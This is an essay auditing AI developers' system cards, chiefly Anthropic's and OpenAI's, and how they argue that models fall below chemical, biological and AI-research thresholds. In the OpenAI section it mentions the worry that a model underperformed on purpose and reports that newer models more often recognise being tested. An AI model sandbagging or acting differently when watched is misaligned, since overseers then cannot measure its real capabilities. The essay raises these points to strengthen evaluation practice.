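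A similar doubt affects one of the automated CB-2 tests, in which the model designs RNA sequences. People attempting it had two or three hours. Mythos 5.1 had a graphics processor, two hours of tool use, and a million tokens, the pieces of words in which developers measure a model's reading and writing. An attacker would have no reason to keep to these limits, even if giving people and models similar amounts of time seems fair. At Anthropic's price for Mythos 5.2, a million tokens of output cost $40, so a well-funded team could buy a billion for $40,000. The developer could address this by showing how the score changes as the token allowance grows. The limit would not be a problem if the score levels off well before a million tokens.

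A system card can also misreport small details of the set-up. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected a section that had given a limit of a million tokens when the budget was unlimited. Nobody reading the original could have known about the error.

### Safe because the last model was safe

Much of the Opus 5.5 argument depends on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. In July, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5.

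There is a practical case for this reasoning. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1, while the randomised biology trial needed eight weeks of laboratory work. No developer could repeat a trial that long for every model at that pace. If two models behave alike on a broad set of tests, evidence about the first is also evidence about the second. AMLAS similarly lets a team reuse old data if it explains why the data still apply.

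The comparison carries the earlier model's uncertainty over to the new one, though, and small differences accumulate. Suppose a threshold lies at 10, the first model is at 6, and each new model gains 0.8. The fifth new model reaches the threshold, even though each differs only modestly from the last. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but doubts that this method would catch the model that eventually crosses that threshold. A developer can guard against this by comparing each new model with a fixed reference as well as its predecessor, and by deciding in advance how large a total change would require a full set of new tests.

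The phrase "several of the weaknesses" also makes the verdict harder to trace. If Mythos 5.1 had six disqualifying weaknesses and Opus 5.5 still had four, the verdict depends on whether one remaining weakness is enough to keep a model below CB-2. It might not be, since an attacker who is good at judging novelty could supply that skill and rely on the model for the rest. Without a rule for combining the weaknesses, a reader can't tell how close the model came to CB-2.

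The CB-2 threshold has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The meaning of "below CB-2" therefore depends on which version applied at the time, and a chain of comparisons that began under the old version needs checking against the new one.

#### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is easier to audit because it includes a numerical test, whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. According to the Opus 5.5 summary, internal measures do not show a sustained doubling.

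Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's conclusion that internal use of Mythos 5.2 falls short of this level. He cites an estimated acceleration of 1.88 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28) and argues that, since the interval includes 2, Anthropic can't rule out that it has crossed the threshold. He also reports that, a day after the release, Anthropic told prospective investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

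Right or wrong, Mowshowitz's objection is specific enough for Anthropic to answer. On CB-2, however, he can only ask what score would have changed the company's mind. A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 may not be as low as it sounds, because a 4 on that scale might already describe a workable plan.

### OpenAI's card and earlier proposals

OpenAI's framework has a High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities and a Critical threshold above it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both of its newest models meet the High threshold. As at Anthropic, the models have crossed the lower threshold, and the safety claim is about the upper one.

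Mowshowitz reports that scores on the High-level biological tests fell slightly, while those on the Critical-level tests rose a little overall. Sorting the tests by threshold helps with traceability, because a reader knows which claim each score is meant to support. But a rise or fall in scores doesn't show how far the models are from Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the models belong at that level but isn't confident.

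The slight fall also needs an explanation. It could be due to chance. OpenAI says it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, so if the tests ran with those refusals in place, the models may have declined questions they could have answered. A model might also have underperformed on purpose, which Mowshowitz says he worries about. For an inability argument, the score would be good evidence of what the model can do only if the fall was due to chance.

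OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their newest models show more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI found more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's two 5.2 models expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It is therefore doubtful that either company's evaluations meet the relevance requirement, even where the tasks are well chosen.

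The comparison suggests that the gaps are not unique to Anthropic. However, it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole because it covers only two companies and Mowshowitz selected most of the passages.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), an earlier proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, found some of the same gaps. It notes that developers' reports may not consistently compare models with people, even when the comparison is highly relevant. It also warns that publishing results only for models with safeguards applied makes them look less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 summary states that a test of political influence campaigns used a variant with reduced safety training, but its paragraph on chemical and biological risks doesn't identify the variant tested.

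*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general checklist, asks whether the developer tested earlier versions without reporting the results, and whether the tested version differed from the released one. The second question applies to Mythos 5.2 because, according to Mowshowitz, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released model. For an inability argument, testing the stronger version is the cautious choice, since its failure is good evidence that the weaker model would fail too. A test of a weaker early version would need much more justification.

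*STREAM (ChemBio)*, which proposes a standard, and Mowshowitz, who reads each card as it appears, both argue that a score should not be reported alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for a human comparison, while Mowshowitz wants the score that would have changed the decision. A developer's conclusion can still be right when these are missing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's threshold decisions ultimately come down to "vibes", but that most of them are good.

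### What a developer has reason to keep back

An item may be missing from a system card because the developer never collected it, put it in another document, or withheld it to avoid helping an attacker. Treating all three as failures would push developers to publish dangerous details, but an auditor who accepts security as a general excuse would never discover that a test had not been run.

Anthropic's August risk report is the other obvious document to check. It contains the updated threshold and a section on the scope of redactions. It predates the release of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, so it is more useful for learning how Anthropic sets the threshold than for finding these models' results.

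Security is a weak reason for most of the gaps in the audit table. An attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing how many graders there were, how often they disagreed, who employed them, or whether the tested model had its safeguards on. Anthropic already publishes the number of participants and the time they had.

A precise account of the model's disqualifying weaknesses would help an auditor judge the CB-2 verdict, but a hostile team could also use it to work out which experts it still had to recruit. Detailed task descriptions carry the same risk, and could also contaminate the training data of later models.

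Whether to publish the pass mark is harder to decide. Publishing it would let outsiders object, as Mowshowitz did over AI research. The developer's staff can aim for a score just below the mark whether or not it is public, so fear of this is a weak reason for secrecy. A stronger reason is that a pass mark may be meaningless without the task it belongs to. The public would learn little from "feasibility of 6 out of 10" unless the developer also described what graders would accept as a 6, and for a real weapon that description could be dangerous. With harmless proxies such as the bacteriophage scenario, the developer could publish much more.

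#### Committing to a test without publishing it

*Evaluation Cards* mentions a partial solution, the cryptographic commitment. Before the test, the developer writes the tasks, the pass mark and the reasons for both in a private file, and adds a long random string so that nobody can guess the contents. It then publishes a short code computed from the file by a program called a hash function. After the test, it gives the file to an assessor who is allowed to see it. The assessor runs the same function on the file, and if the codes match, the developer has not changed it.

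This would stop a developer from moving the pass mark after seeing the score, without revealing anything about the tasks to the public. It wouldn't show that the pass mark was sensible. To prevent selective reporting, the developer would also have to number its commitments publicly and let the assessor open all of them.

The public would still have to trust the assessor. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a Reuters report from October 2026 on a fight over what independent reviews of AI companies should make public. It also cites the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill introduced in July, whose full title includes "National Transparency" and "Independent Evaluation". An evaluation can be independent without being transparent, since an assessor could see every file while the public saw only a verdict. At a minimum, the assessor should be free to publish its own verdict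 on each requirement and to say whether missing evidence was withheld or never existed.

### Verdicts that needed a domain

The audit was easiest for requirements about how Anthropic had carried out its tests, because an auditor could simply check whether a passage identified the graders or gave a pass mark. Two auditors who disagreed about biological weapons could still agree on the verdicts for independence and traceability. Accuracy was nearly as easy to check, because a figure for agreement between graders would mean the same thing whatever the threat. None of these checks required a list of everything Mythos 5.2 might be used for.

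Relevance could be only partly determined. An auditor can see that bacteriophages are not weapons and ask for a justification of the difference. Whether 16 hours is long enough depends on the attackers. It might be more than enough for a group that gives up after a weekend, but it provides little evidence about a state laboratory with two years. The CB-2 threshold refers to rare expert talent without specifying how much time, money or other expertise accompanies it.

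Even the full list of tests and participants wouldn't have shown whether the evaluation met the completeness and representativeness requirements. Two scenarios may be enough or far too few, depending on how many kinds of expertise a novel weapon requires. The 16 participants in each scenario can't be judged representative or unrepresentative until someone describes the population they are meant to represent.

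Suppose Anthropic specified a team of five with doctorates in related subjects, a year to work, and $1 million, and listed the four kinds of rare expertise the team would lack. An auditor could then reject an exercise that tested only two of the four, or one whose participants were all undergraduates. Anthropic may already have such a description in its internal threat model. If so, it could give the list to an outside assessor and publish how many entries the tests cover.
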